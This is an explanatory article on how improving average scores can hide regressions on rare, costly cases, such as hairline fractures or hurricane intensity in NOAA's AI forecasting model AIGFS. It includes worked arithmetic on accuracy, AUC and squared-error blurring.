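# When improving average accuracy quietly degrades performance on rare high-consequence cases

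## Average scores and rare, costly cases

A predictive model can beat its predecessor on the average score that its developers used to choose it and still do worse on the few cases where mistakes do the most harm. In December 2025 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) put into service AIGFS, an AI forecasting model that predicts the paths of hurricanes better than the agency's physics-based model. In the same announcement, NOAA (2025) reported "a degradation in tropical cyclone intensity forecasts", meaning that the new model was worse at predicting the strength of storms. An upgrade in July 2026 improved the intensity forecasts, according to the National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026).

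The agency could report the decline because its staff score storm intensity separately. Many model developers don't publish a separate score of this kind. According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how language models handle rare information, industry leaderboards rarely break results down by group or by type of case. A hospital that replaces its X-ray program, or a bank that replaces its credit model, may see only that the overall score went up.

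### How developers score a model

A predictive model is a mathematical rule that turns an input (today's atmosphere, an X-ray, a loan application) into a prediction. Developers train the model by giving a program past cases with known outcomes and adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions come close to those outcomes. To estimate how the model will do on new cases, they run it on a test set, a collection of cases kept out of training. The FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, describes test data in its glossary as "never shown to the algorithm during training".

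Tabas, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked this way when they built the forerunner of AIGFS, described in *GFS-Powered Machine Learning Weather Prediction*. They started with GraphCast, which Google DeepMind had already trained on decades of weather data. They trained it further on data from March 2021 to September 2022, used the last four months of 2022 to check it during development, and tested it on two forecasts a day throughout 2023. Their baseline, the older or simpler model that a new one has to beat, was the agency's Global Forecast System, which calculates the weather from physical equations. A baseline can be much simpler, even a rule that always gives the same answer.

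A test produces thousands or millions of results. Developers reduce them to an aggregate metric, one number that averages or pools performance over all the test cases, and four such metrics are common.

- Accuracy is the share of cases that the model gets right. A spam filter that sorts 970 of 1,000 emails correctly has an accuracy of 97%.
- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true positive cases that the model detects. If 50 patients have a fracture and the model flags 40 of them, its sensitivity is 80%, however many healthy patients it also flags.
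- RMSE, or root mean square error, is for forecasts of a quantity: square each error, average the squares, take the square root. Temperature errors of 1, 1 and 4 degrees give an RMSE of about 2.4 degrees, above their plain average of 2, because squaring gives the large miss extra weight.
- AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. If a credit model gives the higher risk score to the defaulter in 80% of all pairs of one defaulter and one reliable borrower, its AUC is 0.80. Guessing gives 0.50.

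Accuracy and AUC are the dominant metrics in published research on yes-or-no predictions. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of them, and AUC was the most common at the third, a health conference.

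An average score gives the most weight to the most common cases. Weiss points out in *Mining with Rarity* that when a data set has nine common cases for every rare one, performance on the common cases counts nine times as much towards accuracy. The imbalance is far greater for a global weather model, because a quarter-degree grid has about a million points and a hurricane's strongest winds occupy only a handful of them. An average can hide even more when errors cancel. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which concerns language models that stand in for survey respondents, describes a simulated sample that matches the population's average answer while being wrong for every subgroup.

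### Four kinds of rare case

"Rare" covers several different situations, and a metric that copes with one of them can be useless for another.

Record heat is an extreme value of a quantity. *A Typology of Data Anomalies* (2021) classifies such values separately from rare categories and mentions the usual way of finding them, which is to set a threshold such as three standard deviations from the mean. Someone has to choose that threshold, because temperature has no natural break between "hot" and "extreme". A day can also be rare because its temperature and humidity seldom occur together, even if each is unremarkable on its own.

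A subtle fracture is a rare subtype within the broad label "fracture", which covers both a bone in two pieces and a crack that a tired radiologist might miss. The test set may not record which is which. Weiss gives the example of a blood test for cancer in which a few results come from a rare form of the disease, and warns that such subtypes are hard to identify in real data. Sensitivity and AUC help little because both pool all the fractures, so the obvious ones dominate the score just as common cases dominate accuracy.

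Borrowers with short credit histories are a small group but, unlike a hidden subtype, they are usually easy to identify. The lender knows how long each applicant has had credit, so it can score the model separately on this group. When developers have defined several such groups, they can report worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any of them.

A model that looks for credible threats among millions of posts has to detect a rare outcome. In one data set that Weiss describes, 41 of 937 satellite images show an oil slick, and a threat on a large platform would be much rarer. Weiss notes that AUC handles rare outcomes better than accuracy does because it doesn't emphasize one class over the other.

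These kinds overlap. A threat written in a minority dialect, for example, is a rare outcome within a small group. Rarity can also be relative or absolute. Weiss compares a class that makes up 1% of a thousand cases, which has ten examples, with one that makes up 1% of ten million, which has 100,000. Ten examples are too few to learn from or test on. A hundred thousand are plenty for both, but the class still counts for only 1% of overall accuracy.

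### Why rarity and cost are separate matters

Average scores are a problem for rare high-consequence cases, which make up a small share of the data but whose errors do far more harm than the typical error. Some rare cases matter little. Weiss shows how hard rare patterns are to find with the example of supermarket customers, who seldom buy a food processor and a cooking pan together, but a shop that overlooks this pattern loses little. In criminal sentencing, a wrong prediction can mean a wrongful imprisonment or a wrongful release, but these serious cases are the everyday ones, so an average gives them their full numerical weight.

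Frequency can be counted from the data. Cost cannot, and accuracy supplies an answer of its own. Flores and colleagues make this exact for yes-or-no predictions. Let a false alarm cost *c* and a miss cost 1 − *c*, so that the two add up to one. Then

$$\text{average cost} = c \times (\text{share of false alarms}) + (1-c) \times (\text{share of misses}),$$

where both shares are of all cases. If *c* is one half, the average cost is half the error rate, and accuracy equals one minus twice the average cost. Picking the most accurate model therefore amounts to picking the cheapest one on the assumption that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. AUC does not fix a single cost ratio, but it averages over ratios that depend on the model's own scores. Comparing two models by AUC can thus mean applying different costs to each.

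Tornado forecasts from 1884 show how much the assumption matters. That spring, Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 predictions of "tornado" or "no tornado". Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, reproduce the results: 28 tornadoes correctly predicted, 23 missed, 72 false alarms and 2,680 correct predictions of no tornado. Finley's accuracy was 96.6%, but critics pointed out within months that predicting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%.

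The constant answer has higher accuracy, but its sensitivity is zero and Finley's was 55%. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a missed tornado as *k* units, Finley's errors total 72 + 23*k* units and the constant answer's total 51*k*, so Finley does better when *k* exceeds about 2.6. Ebert and Milne consider failing to predict a severe event usually far more serious than a false alarm, which would favour Finley. But according to a NOAA history, General William B. Hazen ended the army's tornado forecasting in 1887 because he believed a prediction would eventually do more harm than the tornado itself. Counting hits and misses could not have resolved this disagreement, because it is about the value of *k*.

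### Tail gap, smaller tail gain and tail regression

Three findings about rare cases sound alike but support different conclusions. Suppose a hospital chooses X-ray models by overall sensitivity and replaces its old model with a new one. Its test set contains 1,000 X-rays with a fracture, of which 950 show obvious breaks and 50 show hairline cracks. The new model finds more of the obvious breaks. Consider two possible results for the hairline cracks.

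| | Obvious breaks found (of 950) | Hairline cracks found (of 50) | All fractures found (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 855 (90%) | 35 (70%) | 890 (89.0%) |
| New model, if it finds 36 cracks | 912 (96%) | 36 (72%) | 948 (94.8%) |
| New model, if it finds 30 cracks | 912 (96%) | 30 (60%) | 942 (94.2%) |

Every row contains a tail gap, meaning the model does worse on the rare cases than on the common ones. A tail gap can be established by testing a single model, so it doesn't show how any earlier model performed.

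If the new model finds 36 cracks, detection has risen by six percentage points for obvious breaks and by two for cracks. This is a smaller tail gain, in which patients with hairline cracks benefit, but less than other patients do.

If the new model finds 30 cracks, it has a tail regression, in the programmer's sense of a step backwards. It misses five more cracks than the old model, although its overall score is more than five points higher.

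Only a tail regression shows that changing the model worsened performance on the rare cases. A tail gap may have existed for years, and may even have been wider under the old model. Writers on the subject often cite evidence of a gap as though it were evidence of a decline, so each study discussed below carries one of the three labels. Weiss, for instance, reports a tail gap in an analysis of 26 data sets, where rules that predicted the rarer class were wrong two to three times as often as rules for the common class. Replacing Finley's forecasts with a constant "no tornado" would have been a tail regression, because accuracy would have risen from 96.6% to 98.2% while sensitivity fell from 55% to zero.

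The hospital could not use the last column to tell the two outcomes apart, because they differ there by 0.6 points and both look like a clear success. Reynolds (2026) concludes in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that whoever reports a test result has to keep the level of detail that later decisions will need, because an average can make quite different situations look the same.

A label also depends on what the testers measured. The first version of AIGFS forecast the paths of hurricanes better than its baseline but their strength worse, so its tail regression was in intensity alone. New models can also improve more on rare cases than on average. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compared forecasting systems on the tropical cyclones of 2025 and found that two AI systems improved on a physics-based baseline by more in the regions around cyclones than over the whole globe, although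 both still tended to forecast winds that were too weak.

Whether a model improved more on the tail than on common cases can depend on whether the gain is measured in percentage points or as a share of errors removed. If the new X-ray model had raised detection of hairline cracks from 70% to 79%, the gain would have been nine points, compared with six for obvious breaks. But it would have removed only 30% of the missed cracks, compared with 60% of the missed breaks. A tail regression is a decline by both measures, though it takes enough rare cases to show one credibly. A difference of five X-rays out of 50 could still be chance.

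## How an average can rise while rare cases get worse

In the X-ray example, the overall score could rise while detection of hairline cracks fell, because only one fracture in twenty was a crack. The same arithmetic applies to any metric that averages over cases. Divide a test set into subgroups so that each case belongs to exactly one. If subgroup *g* holds a share $p_g$ of the cases and the model gets a fraction $a_g$ of them right, overall accuracy is the sum of $p_g a_g$ over all subgroups. A second model tested on the same cases faces the same shares, so the difference between the two averages is

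$$\Delta A=\sum_g p_g\,\Delta a_g .$$

The change in average accuracy is the sum of the changes in each subgroup's accuracy, weighted by the subgroup's share of the cases. This holds only if both models are tested on the same cases. If a hospital tests its old model on last year's X-rays and its new one on this year's, the average can rise just because this year's X-rays include fewer hard-to-spot hairline fractures.

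With only two subgroups, and a share *p* of rare cases, the average rises despite a loss on the rare cases whenever

$$\text{gain on common cases} > \frac{p}{1-p}\times\text{loss on rare cases}.$$

If rare cases are 0.5% of the data, there is one for every 199 common cases. Average accuracy then rises even if accuracy on rare cases falls from 100% to zero, as long as accuracy on common cases improves by just over half a point. In a less extreme example, a rare error might do 100 times as much harm as a common one.

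| | Common cases right (99.5% of data) | Rare cases right (0.5% of data) | Overall accuracy | Expected cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 80% | 89.95% | 0.1995 |
| New model | 92% | 60% | 91.84% | 0.2796 |

Common cases add 0.995 × 2 = 1.99 points to average accuracy and rare cases subtract 0.005 × 20 = 0.10, so the average rises by 1.89 points. In 100,000 cases, the new model makes 1,990 fewer errors on common cases and 100 more on rare ones.

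In the cost column, a common error is one unit and a rare error is 100. The old model's expected cost per case is 0.995 × 0.10 × 1 + 0.005 × 0.20 × 100 = 0.1995, about half of it from rare cases. The new model lowers expected cost by 0.0199 on common cases but raises it by 0.1 on rare ones, a net increase of about 40%. This is a tail regression whatever the costs are, but whether the new model is worse overall depends on them. The two models have the same expected cost when a rare error costs about 20 times as much as a common one.

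### What other metrics hide

Developers who know that accuracy gives little weight to small classes often use a macro-average, which weights every class equally. The usual example is balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on each class. If the rare cases in the table were a labelled class of their own, balanced accuracy would fall from 85% to 76% and reveal the decline.

Balanced accuracy fails to correct for rare cases when they are an unlabelled subtype inside a larger class. *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts* (Maxson, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a class in which 90% of cases belong to one subtype and 10% to another. A model detects 95% of the large subtype and 10% of the small one. Its sensitivity for the whole class is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 86.5%, and balanced accuracy uses that figure. Weighting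 the two subtypes equally would give a sensitivity of 52.5%. The paper's method estimates which subtype each test case probably belongs to and gives smaller subtypes more weight, but someone still has to label the subtypes in the training data. The adjusted score was sometimes higher than the ordinary one because some small subtypes were easier to classify than the large ones.

AUC behaves in the same way when the positive cases fall into subtypes. A randomly chosen fracture is an obvious break 95% of the time and a hairline crack 5% of the time, so

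$$\text{AUC}_{\text{fracture}} = 0.95\,\text{AUC}_{\text{obvious}} + 0.05\,\text{AUC}_{\text{crack}},$$

where both terms on the right use the same healthy patients as negatives. If the AUC for obvious breaks rises from 0.95 to 0.97 and the AUC for cracks falls from 0.80 to 0.70, the overall figure still rises, from 0.943 to 0.957.

The formula is longer for borrowers because a subgroup such as people with short credit histories contains both defaulters and reliable payers. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on clinical prediction, expresses overall AUC as a weighted sum of the AUC within each group and the AUC for pairs that cross groups, with each term weighted by its share of all pairs. If people with short histories are 0.5% of defaulters and 0.5% of reliable payers, only one pair in 40,000 consists of two such people. A lender could lose all ability to tell defaulters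 from reliable payers within this group, and the pairs inside the group would barely change the overall AUC.

Cross-group pairs can also mislead in the other direction, by lowering pooled AUC when no group is worse off. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, construct a score that ranks perfectly inside each of three equal groups but places almost everyone in one group above everyone in the next. Its pooled AUC is 0.67, so it loses to a rival score whose AUC is 0.71 in every group. They also compared 35 ways of estimating whether a language model's answer is wrong, using 11,019 saved answers. In 66 of the 595 pairs of methods, one method won on all four sets of questions but lost under some mixture of them. They do not claim that such reversals are common or that every mixture is realistic.

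AUC also fails to account for the operating threshold, the score above which the model raises an alarm. Suppose every healthy patient scores below 0.3, every hairline crack scores 0.4 and every obvious break scores above 0.6. AUC is a perfect 1.0 for both kinds of fracture, but with the threshold at 0.5, the hospital detects every obvious break and no hairline cracks.

Squaring gives large errors more weight, so RMSE is less likely to hide worse performance on rare cases. The identity holds exactly for the mean squared error, before the square root. Suppose a model's RMSE is 1 degree on ordinary days and 4 degrees on the 0.5% of days with extreme heat. The mean squared error is 0.995 × 1² + 0.005 × 4² = 1.075, and the extreme days supply 7% of it, about fifteen times their share of the data. If a new model cuts the error on ordinary days to 0.95 degrees but raises it to 5 degrees on extreme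 days, overall RMSE still improves, from 1.037 to 1.011. It would have become worse only if the error on extreme days had reached 6 degrees, and then by about a thousandth of a degree.

### Training on the average

The average enters twice, when a program trains a model and when developers choose among trained models. During training, the program works out how a small change in each of the model's internal numbers would alter the average error. The list of these effects is the gradient, and the program moves the numbers a small step in the direction that lowers the average. Write $g_c$ and $g_r$ for the gradients of the error on common and rare cases. For a step of size η, the error on rare cases changes by approximately

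$$-\eta\left[(1-p)\,g_r\cdot g_c + p\,\lVert g_r\rVert^2\right].$$

The product $g_r\cdot g_c$ is positive when the same adjustment reduces error on both rare and common cases. For example, a better detector of bone edges should find more breaks and more cracks. When the product is negative, an adjustment that helps common cases hurts rare ones, and only the second term, which shrinks with the rare cases' share *p*, offsets the harm. Training therefore makes performance on rare cases worse only if the product is negative, and a small *p* then makes this likely. Developers can give rare cases more weight by changing the training objective.

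A common source of conflict is a shortcut, a feature that gives the right answer in most cases and the wrong one in a few. In Waterbirds, a standard benchmark for this problem, a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds in images where the background usually matches the bird. A classifier tested in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) was right on 97.3% of landbirds shown over land but only 56.5% of waterbirds shown over land. This is another tail gap, and it becomes a tail regression if a new model relies on the background more than its predecessor did.

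*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) describes another such conflict in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Developers commonly train on random crops of each photograph because this raises average accuracy. But a tight crop of a car may show little except a wheel, so the model learns to label pictures of wheels as "car". With the strongest cropping, accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes fell by about 5%.

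Much of that decline was an artifact of the labels. Many ImageNet photographs fit more than one label, and when Kirichenko and colleagues accepted any plausible answer, accuracy on the same 50 classes fell by only 1%. Accuracy on "barn spider" had dropped from 63% to 47% with the original labels, but with the corrected labels it was highest under the strongest cropping. Even after the correction, 37 classes were still more than four points worse. That count may be too high, because each class is compared with its own best result at any level of cropping, and the best of several noisy results tends to overstate the true accuracy.

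A model can do well on a subgroup that makes up little of its training data. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), models became more accurate on some subgroups when those subgroups made up more of the training data. On others, such as age groups in the hospital data set MIMIC, models were equally accurate whether they had trained only on that subgroup or entirely without it.

### Choosing a model by its average

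Developers usually train many candidate models, with different settings or random starting numbers, and keep the one with the best average. This selection can worsen performance on rare cases even if training never raised any candidate's average by making rare cases worse.

Suppose a team trains 100 candidate models and picks the one with the highest overall score. Accuracy varies across candidates with a standard deviation of 1 point on common cases and 10 points on rare ones, and the two are unrelated. If rare cases make up 0.5% of the data, a 10-point difference on them moves the overall score by 0.05 points, so the correlation between overall score and rare-case accuracy is only 0.05. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chosen model will beat the average candidate by about 2.5 points on common cases but by little more than 1 point on rare ones. It has a 45% chance of being worse than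 the average candidate on rare cases. If the model it replaces happened to be good at rare cases, accuracy on them is likely to fall.

The result changes greatly if the two accuracies are correlated. Choosing by average accuracy would raise expected accuracy on rare cases by about 13 points if the correlation were 0.5, and lower it by about 12 points if the correlation were −0.5.

Real models can have similar average scores but very different results elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) proposed stress tests, which use specially designed inputs to check properties that the usual test score does not determine. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) summarises the experiments, in which researchers trained several versions of a model that usually differed only in their random starting numbers. The versions had nearly the same test score,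 but their results varied far more on stress tests such as pixelated images, sometimes ten times as much. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) reports that repeated training runs on COMPAS, a data set about reoffending, had roughly similar overall error, while error rates for racial groups varied widely.

More recent work finds the pattern in benchmarks with labelled subgroups. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compared ways of balancing the training data on four such benchmarks, including Waterbirds and a set of online comments. Apart from one method that discards data, the choice of method changed average accuracy modestly and worst-group accuracy much more. In *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026), the method with the highest average accuracy, 89.9%, was right on only 18.5% of its worst group.

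Choosing by worst-group performance instead works only if the test set is large enough to measure it. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) tried both criteria in a simulation designed to make them conflict. With 26,000 training points per run, choosing by worst-group performance improved results for that group. With 260, the estimate was so noisy that this could make the group's results worse, and choosing by the overall average was often more reliable.

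### How closely rare cases follow the average

The identity proves that a hidden decline is possible, but it can't be used to estimate how often one occurs. That depends largely on whether models that do better on common cases also tend to do better on rare ones. Most of the evidence is on a related question, whether models that score well on data like their training data also score well on data from other sources.

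Models that are more accurate on data resembling their training data are usually also more accurate on data that differs from it. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found a strong positive correlation between the two accuracies across a wide range of models for everyday photographs, satellite images and wildlife pictures. The correlation was weaker for some artificial corruptions of images and for tissue slides from different hospitals. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can make the correlation negative.

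Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the positive correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data results from averaging, in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. For chest X-rays, they used 1,800 models trained to separate normal images from abnormal ones in four collections, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across models, the correlation was 0.86. The researchers then used a program to search the new collection for a set of images on which the correlation was as low as possible. On a subset of 55,000 images it was −0.60, so the models that did better on familiar data tended to do worse on these images. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the final check used models that had not been used in the search.

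A subset with a clearly negative correlation could contain about half the test data in a set of online comments, but only 6% in a set of drawings and photographs.

It is less clear how far this applies to rare high-consequence cases. A subset with 77% of the images is not rare, and the program picked it for its negative correlation. Random subsets still had a strong positive correlation. For the images that models most often got wrong, the correlation was near zero, so a better average predicted neither improvement nor decline. The chest X-ray subset also has no simple medical description. Salaudeen and colleagues link it to certain conditions of the membrane around the lungs, but the label for these applied to 68% of the subset, only modestly more than the 61% in the full collection.

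Newer kinds of model may behave differently. Salaudeen and colleagues found positive correlations, from 0.62 to 1.00, on the same subsets for vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text and had no specific training for these tasks. They warn against reading this as robustness, because the familiar and unfamiliar data may both have been new to these models, or both may have been in their training data.

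For language models, the best evidence shows uneven improvement and no decline. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models of increasing size and measured how well each predicted written English from different countries. Predictions improved for every country, but Nigerian English fell 0.3% to 0.8% further behind American English with each tenfold increase in computation, and Sri Lankan English fell 0.5% to 0.9% further behind. Canadian English caught up. Predictions tended to improve faster for countries with more English speakers online. On exam questions, by contrast, the gaps between academic subjects mostly closed as the models grew. All 255 models were small by current standards, so these trends may not hold for today's largest systems.

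A correlation across hundreds of models doesn't show what happens when one particular model replaces another. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?*, introduced a method that automatically searches for the subgroups where a proposed model and the existing one differ most. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) counted such differences among clinical models. A random forest and a logistic regression differed by more than a preset clinical minimum in 9 of 158 subgroups. Among five candidate models, at least one pair differed by that much in 67 subgroups. These counts include differences in either direction, so only some would be declines for a hospital that switched models. They are also hard to act on, because the ranking of subgroups in one part of the data had almost no relation to the differences in another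 (correlation 0.03).

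## Why training on squared error flattens extreme weather

Weather models trained on squared error usually underestimate the strength of violent storms, even though squaring gives large errors extra weight. When nobody can know exactly where a storm will be, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is a blurred storm with weaker winds. Blurring therefore improves the average score but removes the damaging winds from the forecast.

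### How AI weather models learn

A physics-based model such as NOAA's Global Forecast System (GFS) divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move through it. A ten-day forecast on a quarter-degree grid can take hours on a computing cluster. AI weather models instead learn from past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. Once trained, they are very fast. The version of GraphCast that Tabas and colleagues built at NOAA makes a ten-day forecast in two minutes on one graphics processor.

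Most of the past weather data used for training comes from ERA5, a reconstruction published by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Measurements don't cover the whole atmosphere, so ERA5 combines observations with a physics-based simulation to estimate its full state. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017.

GraphCast takes the current weather and the weather six hours ago and predicts the weather six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as input to predict the next six hours, and repeats this to forecast up to ten days ahead. Each step produces about 86 million numbers (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025, *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*). The training program compares these numbers with a reconstruction of the actual weather, squares the differences and takes a weighted average. Training reduces this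 average, which is called the loss.

### Why the best-scoring forecast is an average

Let *Y* be tomorrow's wind speed at one place. Today's weather doesn't determine it exactly, so *Y* has a range of possible values with some mean μ. For any single forecast *f*,

$$E[(Y-f)^2]=E[(Y-\mu)^2]+(\mu-f)^2 .$$

The forecast error *Y* − *f* equals (*Y* − μ) + (μ − *f*), where *Y* is the actual weather, *f* is the forecast, and μ is the mean of all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are given today's weather. Squaring this and averaging over those outcomes removes the cross term, because *Y* − μ averages to zero, and leaves two terms. The first is the variance of the weather itself, which no forecast can change. The second is (μ − *f*)², which is zero only if *f* equals μ. The forecast that minimises expected squared error is therefore the mean, μ.

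That mean may be a value that never occurs. Suppose a storm will hit one of two neighbouring grid cells, each equally likely, with winds of 40 m/s in the cell it hits and 10 m/s in the other.

| Forecast | Squared error per cell if the storm hits the left cell | If it hits the right cell | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s in both cells | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| 40 m/s left, 10 m/s right | 0 | 900 | 450 |

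A forecast that puts a realistic storm in the wrong cell is penalized twice, once for missing the storm where it was and again for predicting one where it wasn't. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. The flat forecast halves the expected squared error, but it never includes hurricane-force winds, which start at about 33 m/s. The sharp forecast always has the right maximum wind but puts it in the wrong cell half the time.

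Training on absolute error instead of squared error would not solve the problem. The forecast that minimizes expected absolute error is the median, and if a storm has less than an even chance of hitting a grid cell, the median there is ordinary weather.

The blurring fades as the storm's position becomes more certain. If the left cell has a 90% chance of being hit, the mean forecast is 37 m/s there and 13 m/s next door. Subich and colleagues give a general version of this relation. Scale the real weather so that its standard deviation is 1, and let the forecast have standard deviation *s* and correlation ρ with what happens. The expected squared error is then

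$$s^2+1-2s\rho ,$$

which is lowest when *s* = ρ. With a correlation of 0.6, the best-scoring forecast has only 60% of the real weather's variability.

Small features are harder to predict than large ones, and all features are harder to predict further into the future, so the flattening is worst for small features several days ahead. Subich and colleagues found that waves about 1,250 km long had lost a quarter of their energy in GraphCast's five-day forecasts, although the model's grid points are at most 28 km apart.

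### Hurricane tracks improve and intensities get worse

A hurricane drifts with steering winds, which form patterns thousands of kilometres across. Patterns of this size occur every day, and a model that predicts them well will also predict storm tracks well. A hurricane's intensity, its maximum sustained wind, depends on a core whose strongest winds may blow only 40 km from the centre. If the forecast position is wrong by 100 km, the steering pattern looks much the same, but the core is in the wrong place. A model trained on squared error should therefore forecast tracks well but underestimate intensity.

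DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts*, tested this with four AI models on Northern Hemisphere tropical cyclones from May to November 2023. They scored more than 1,200 forecasts using the US National Hurricane Center's procedures. In the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, GraphCast's track errors were 15% smaller than those of the best operational model at four days and 28% smaller at five. The actual advantage may be smaller. In a comparison of the models' raw output across the whole hemisphere, GraphCast beat ECMWF's physics-based model by at most 13%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

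The intensity results are clearer. The AI models' raw three-day forecasts were off by about 40 knots (21 m/s) on average, and nearly all were too weak. Even after a standard adjustment removed part of this bias, the errors were larger than those of a simple statistical baseline that uses only the storm's recent behaviour and data from past storms.

DeMaria and colleagues also checked whether the double penalty could explain the weakening. They drew an idealised storm with winds of 53 knots, moved its centre by 15 km (the typical growth in track error over six hours) and calculated which storm at the new position would have the smallest squared error against the original. It was weaker and wider. They repeated the step 28 times to imitate a seven-day forecast, and the final maximum wind was close to the AI models' maximum.

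The real models weakened their storms faster in the first 12 hours. DeMaria and colleagues attribute this to the double penalty combined with the training data, because ERA5 understates hurricane winds. The data used to start each forecast seem to matter less. In the published version of their study, starting from ECMWF's analysis of current conditions significantly improved the tracks but hardly changed the intensities.

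NOAA found the same split in the forerunner of AIGFS. Tabas and colleagues compared two versions of GraphCast with the GFS. One main measure was the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, a standard summary of large-scale weather. The AI forecasts' RMSE was higher than that of the GFS for the first two days but about 10% lower at ten days. In the North Atlantic, both versions predicted hurricane tracks better than the GFS but intensity worse at every lead time. Tabas and colleagues graph the hurricane errors but give no percentages. In the western North Pacific, track forecasts were slightly better than the GFS's, and intensity forecasts were worse up to day five, after which there were few storms to compare. *NOAA's Project EAGLE to Accelerate AI Weather Prediction Advances*, by Frolov, Wang and colleagues, reports that both versions underpredicted hurricane intensity in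 the Atlantic.

ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, has the same problem as GraphCast. ECMWF reports that AIFS typically cuts medium-range errors by 5–15% compared with its physics-based model and substantially reduces cyclone position errors, but generally has larger intensity errors. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) describes AIFS's intensity forecasts in the 2025 hurricane season as having essentially no skill.

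These are declines in intensity accuracy on rare cases. The intensity scores cover all tropical cyclones, including weak ones, so they don't show how much of the decline comes from the strongest storms.

### NOAA's two accounts of AIGFS

NOAA has published conflicting descriptions of the first operational version of AIGFS. In its December 2025 launch notice, NOAA reported that the model's intensity forecasts were worse than those of the GFS. But in that month's *Change Log* entry, NOAA listed two changes in version 1.0 meant to fix intensity, a spectral loss (a loss based on waves of different sizes) and new weights for the levels of the atmosphere. According to the entry, intensity forecasts with these changes are "now comparable to the GFS forecast".

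Other documents support the launch notice. Two months before the launch, the model's developers described its intensity forecasts as "somewhat degraded" in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025). The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026) lists the replacement of squared error with a spectral loss among the changes in version 1.1, which went into service on July 27, 2026. This implies that version 1.0 still used squared error.

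The most likely explanation is that the change log lists work under version 1.0 that was released publicly in version 1.1. But the two lists of changes don't match exactly. The notice for version 1.1 omits the new weights for atmospheric levels and includes other changes, such as four years of NOAA data for the final training.

Version 1.0 did forecast large-scale weather better than the GFS. *Development of Operational Verification Capability* (Shi, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) reports a statistically significant gain in how closely version 1.0's forecasts of pressure patterns matched the real departures from normal. That confirms the tail regression in version 1.0. It is less clear whether version 1.1 has caught up with the GFS on intensity, because the National Weather Service announced an improvement without giving figures.

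The decline did not necessarily make hurricane warnings worse, because NOAA runs AIGFS alongside the GFS and its hurricane forecasters combine several models. When DeMaria and colleagues added all four AI models to a combination used for track forecasts, five-day track errors fell by 11%. Adding them to the combination used for intensity made its forecasts slightly worse at every lead time, so forecasters have good reason to use the AI models for track and other models for intensity.

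### Training on longer forecasts adds to the blurring

How much squared error flattens a storm depends heavily on how far ahead the model has to forecast during training. A storm can't move far off course in six hours, so averaging it over its possible positions still gives a fairly sharp storm. After three days those positions may be hundreds of kilometres apart, and the average is a broad, weak storm.

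Developers usually train the model first on single six-hour steps and then on chains of its own predictions, a stage known as rollout. For the operational AIFS, the chains grew from 12 to 72 hours. Training on longer chains makes forecasts for later days more accurate on average, but it also means the loss penalises a misplaced storm on day three.

*Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* (Philippé, Van den Bleeken et al., 2026) isolates the effect of rollout. It takes a model similar to AIFS that was trained on ERA5 and trains it further on ECMWF's more recent analyses, once with rollout and once without, using squared error both times. It then compares both versions with ECMWF's physics-based model on cyclones from 2022 to 2024.

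With rollout, the model had much better tracks than the physics-based model and far too weak storms. Without it, the model kept most of the gain in track accuracy and matched the physics-based model on intensity, measured by the air pressure at the storm's centre. Beyond 36 hours it did better. Four days before Cyclone Mocha reached a central pressure of 944 hectopascals in May 2023, the version without rollout predicted 946, the physics-based model 959 and the version with rollout 971. (Lower pressure means a stronger storm.)

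But the version with rollout had the better score on 500-hectopascal height. A developer who chose by that score would have picked the version that was worse at cyclone intensity.

NOAA's two versions of GraphCast fit this pattern. One started from DeepMind's finished model and trained on chains of up to 84 hours. The other went back to single six-hour steps and worked up to 72 hours. The version trained on longer chains improved more overall but had larger intensity errors. The developers used that kind of fine-tuning to create AIGFS.

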